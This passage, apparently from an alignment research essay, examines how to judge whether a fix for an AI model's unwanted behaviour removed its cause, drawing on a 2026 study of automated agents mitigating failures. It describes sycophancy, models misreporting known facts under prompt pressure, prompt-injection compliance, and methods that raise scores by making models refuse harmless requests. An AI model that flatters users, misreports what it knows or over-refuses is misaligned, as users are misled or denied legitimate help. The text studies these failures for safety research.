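"The fix worked, so the cause was right" is a valid inference only if four things are true:

1. The behaviour really became rarer.
2. The fix made it rarer, not another change made at the same time.
3. The fix worked by removing the proposed cause, not by suppressing the behaviour.
4. The fix did not also remove a different cause.

Chance can make a useless fix look effective, especially if developers try many and report the best. If 150 equally good fixes had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the one with the highest score would on average look about 8 points better than it was. Developers should therefore retrain with that fix and measure it again before drawing conclusions.

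A control run accounts for the effects of other changes, but it can't show whether an intervention removed the cause of a behaviour or only suppressed it. An output filter that deletes the word "goblin" would work equally well whether the goblins came from a reward, from reused outputs or from something else. Its chance of success is the same under every explanation, so the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and success gives no evidence about the cause. OpenAI did something similar when it added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress goblins. Removing the suspected reward and retraining gives far better evidence. If this had a 90% chance of reducing the behaviour when the reward is the cause and a 5% chance when it isn't, success would multiply the odds that the reward is the cause by 18.

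Deleting training data often removes more than one possible cause of a behavior. If deleting the customer-service transcripts stopped the chatbot's closing questions, the cause might have been the closing questions in the transcripts or the transcripts' subservient tone. To distinguish these, the developer could delete only the questions and train on the rest.

The developer can't safely conclude from a failed fix that the suspected cause was wrong if either of two rewards is enough to produce the behaviour. The developer can check for this by training models with both rewards, each one alone, and neither, as in this invented example.

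| | Reward B kept | Reward B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A kept | 12% of responses | 11% |
| Reward A removed | 11% | 1% |

With two suspected causes, training every combination five times takes 20 runs, and each additional cause doubles that number. Developers could therefore do this only for a few causes that auditors consider plausible.

### Ten failures fixed without a confirmed diagnosis

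AI agents can now fix some undesirable behaviours without anyone confirming the cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

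Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

For each method, the agents had to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises, and they could consult a literature survey that covered these causes. The paper was fixed before the results came in, so an agent could not change its explanation to fit them. However, methods were judged by their benchmark scores and by checks that the model had kept its general abilities. Nobody tested the explanations, and the papers did not have to include predictions that would distinguish an explanation from its rivals.

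The fixes also left the original causes in place. One paper attributed sycophancy to earlier training that rewards agreement. The agent could not redo that training, so its method added training that taught the model to prefer keeping its answer when a user objected. This could work even if the sycophancy had a different cause.

A method's score may reveal little about the diagnosis behind it, as the results for deception show. The best method by an agent and the best proposal by a human researcher rested on nearly the same explanation: the model knows the correct fact, but pressure in the prompt changes what it reports. In support, the researcher cited an earlier experiment in which copying the same model's internal activity from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. Both methods trained the model to answer as it would without pressure,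 yet the agent's version scored higher. The difference must have come from the details of the training, which the agents, unlike the human researchers, could refine over many attempts.

A good diagnosis could also look bad if the treatment were weak. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents working on sycophancy to ordinary training on example answers, which the agents could generate freely, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The best method closed 18.7% when the agents could also train a model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single search, but the differences are large. A trial that limited developers to ordinary training on example answers might have rejected a correct explanation.

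Testing a fix on new benchmarks can show that it is too narrow. Agents scored on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means that it made the model worse. A method that had removed a general cause should have helped on all three.

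Success on new benchmarks is weaker evidence than failure, because the effects of broad suppression also carry over to them. In a test on harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, while methods that passed the check for excessive refusal closed 28.6%. A trial of audits would need the same check, because otherwise the audit that led to the model that refused the most requests could rank first.

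The study is therefore good evidence that agents can reduce well-defined failures in small models, but not that the agents' explanations are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research may look compelling while containing critical errors that nobody detects. A false explanation for a successful fix could be one of these errors. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, which could bring the behaviour back if its cause is still present.

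### What these methods rank and what they miss

Predictions and trials can rank audits of unplanned behaviours when nobody has established the causes. An audit also scores higher in a trial for finding a main cause than a minor one, because removing the main cause reduces the behaviour more. A two-by-two table does not capture this difference. Trials also avoid the need for a judge to decide whether a vague report matches the truth, because they show whether developers can act on it.

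The best audit may depend on what the developer needs. *Assessing case definitions in the absence of a diagnostic gold standard* (2005) argues that the best definition of a disorder can vary with its purpose. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop a model's habit before next week's release may need only a precise description of when it occurs, while one who wants to prevent it in the next model needs to know the cause. A trial of audits should measure the outcome the developer wants, and it should include developers who get no audit report. The automated researchers made large improvements without a report, so a fix that follows an audit is not by itself evidence that the audit helped.

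Trials provide much less information about the causes an audit misses. If a behaviour falls from 12% of responses to 5% after retraining, some cause probably remains, but the result does not show how many causes remain or whether another audit would have found them. An audit can have missed a cause even if the behaviour falls to zero. If the behaviour needed two causes together, removing one would stop it, but the other could contribute to the same problem in a later model.

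When an audit finds no problem, developers have nothing to remove, but they could follow the models it cleared, much as medical researchers follow patients who tested negative and count how many become ill. Suppose an audit flags 40 of 200 customised chatbots, and 12 of those 40 and 8 of the other 160 are later found to have seriously misbehaved. The rates are 30% and 5%, a relative risk of 6. If developers had repaired most of the flagged chatbots before release, perhaps only 3 of the 40 would have misbehaved. The relative risk would then be 1.5, and the audit would look much less useful than it was because developers had acted on its findings.

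The 5% rate among the cleared chatbots does not have this problem, so it is the better figure to track. It is still only a lower limit on what the audit missed, since users may never notice a subtle bias or a behaviour with a rare trigger.
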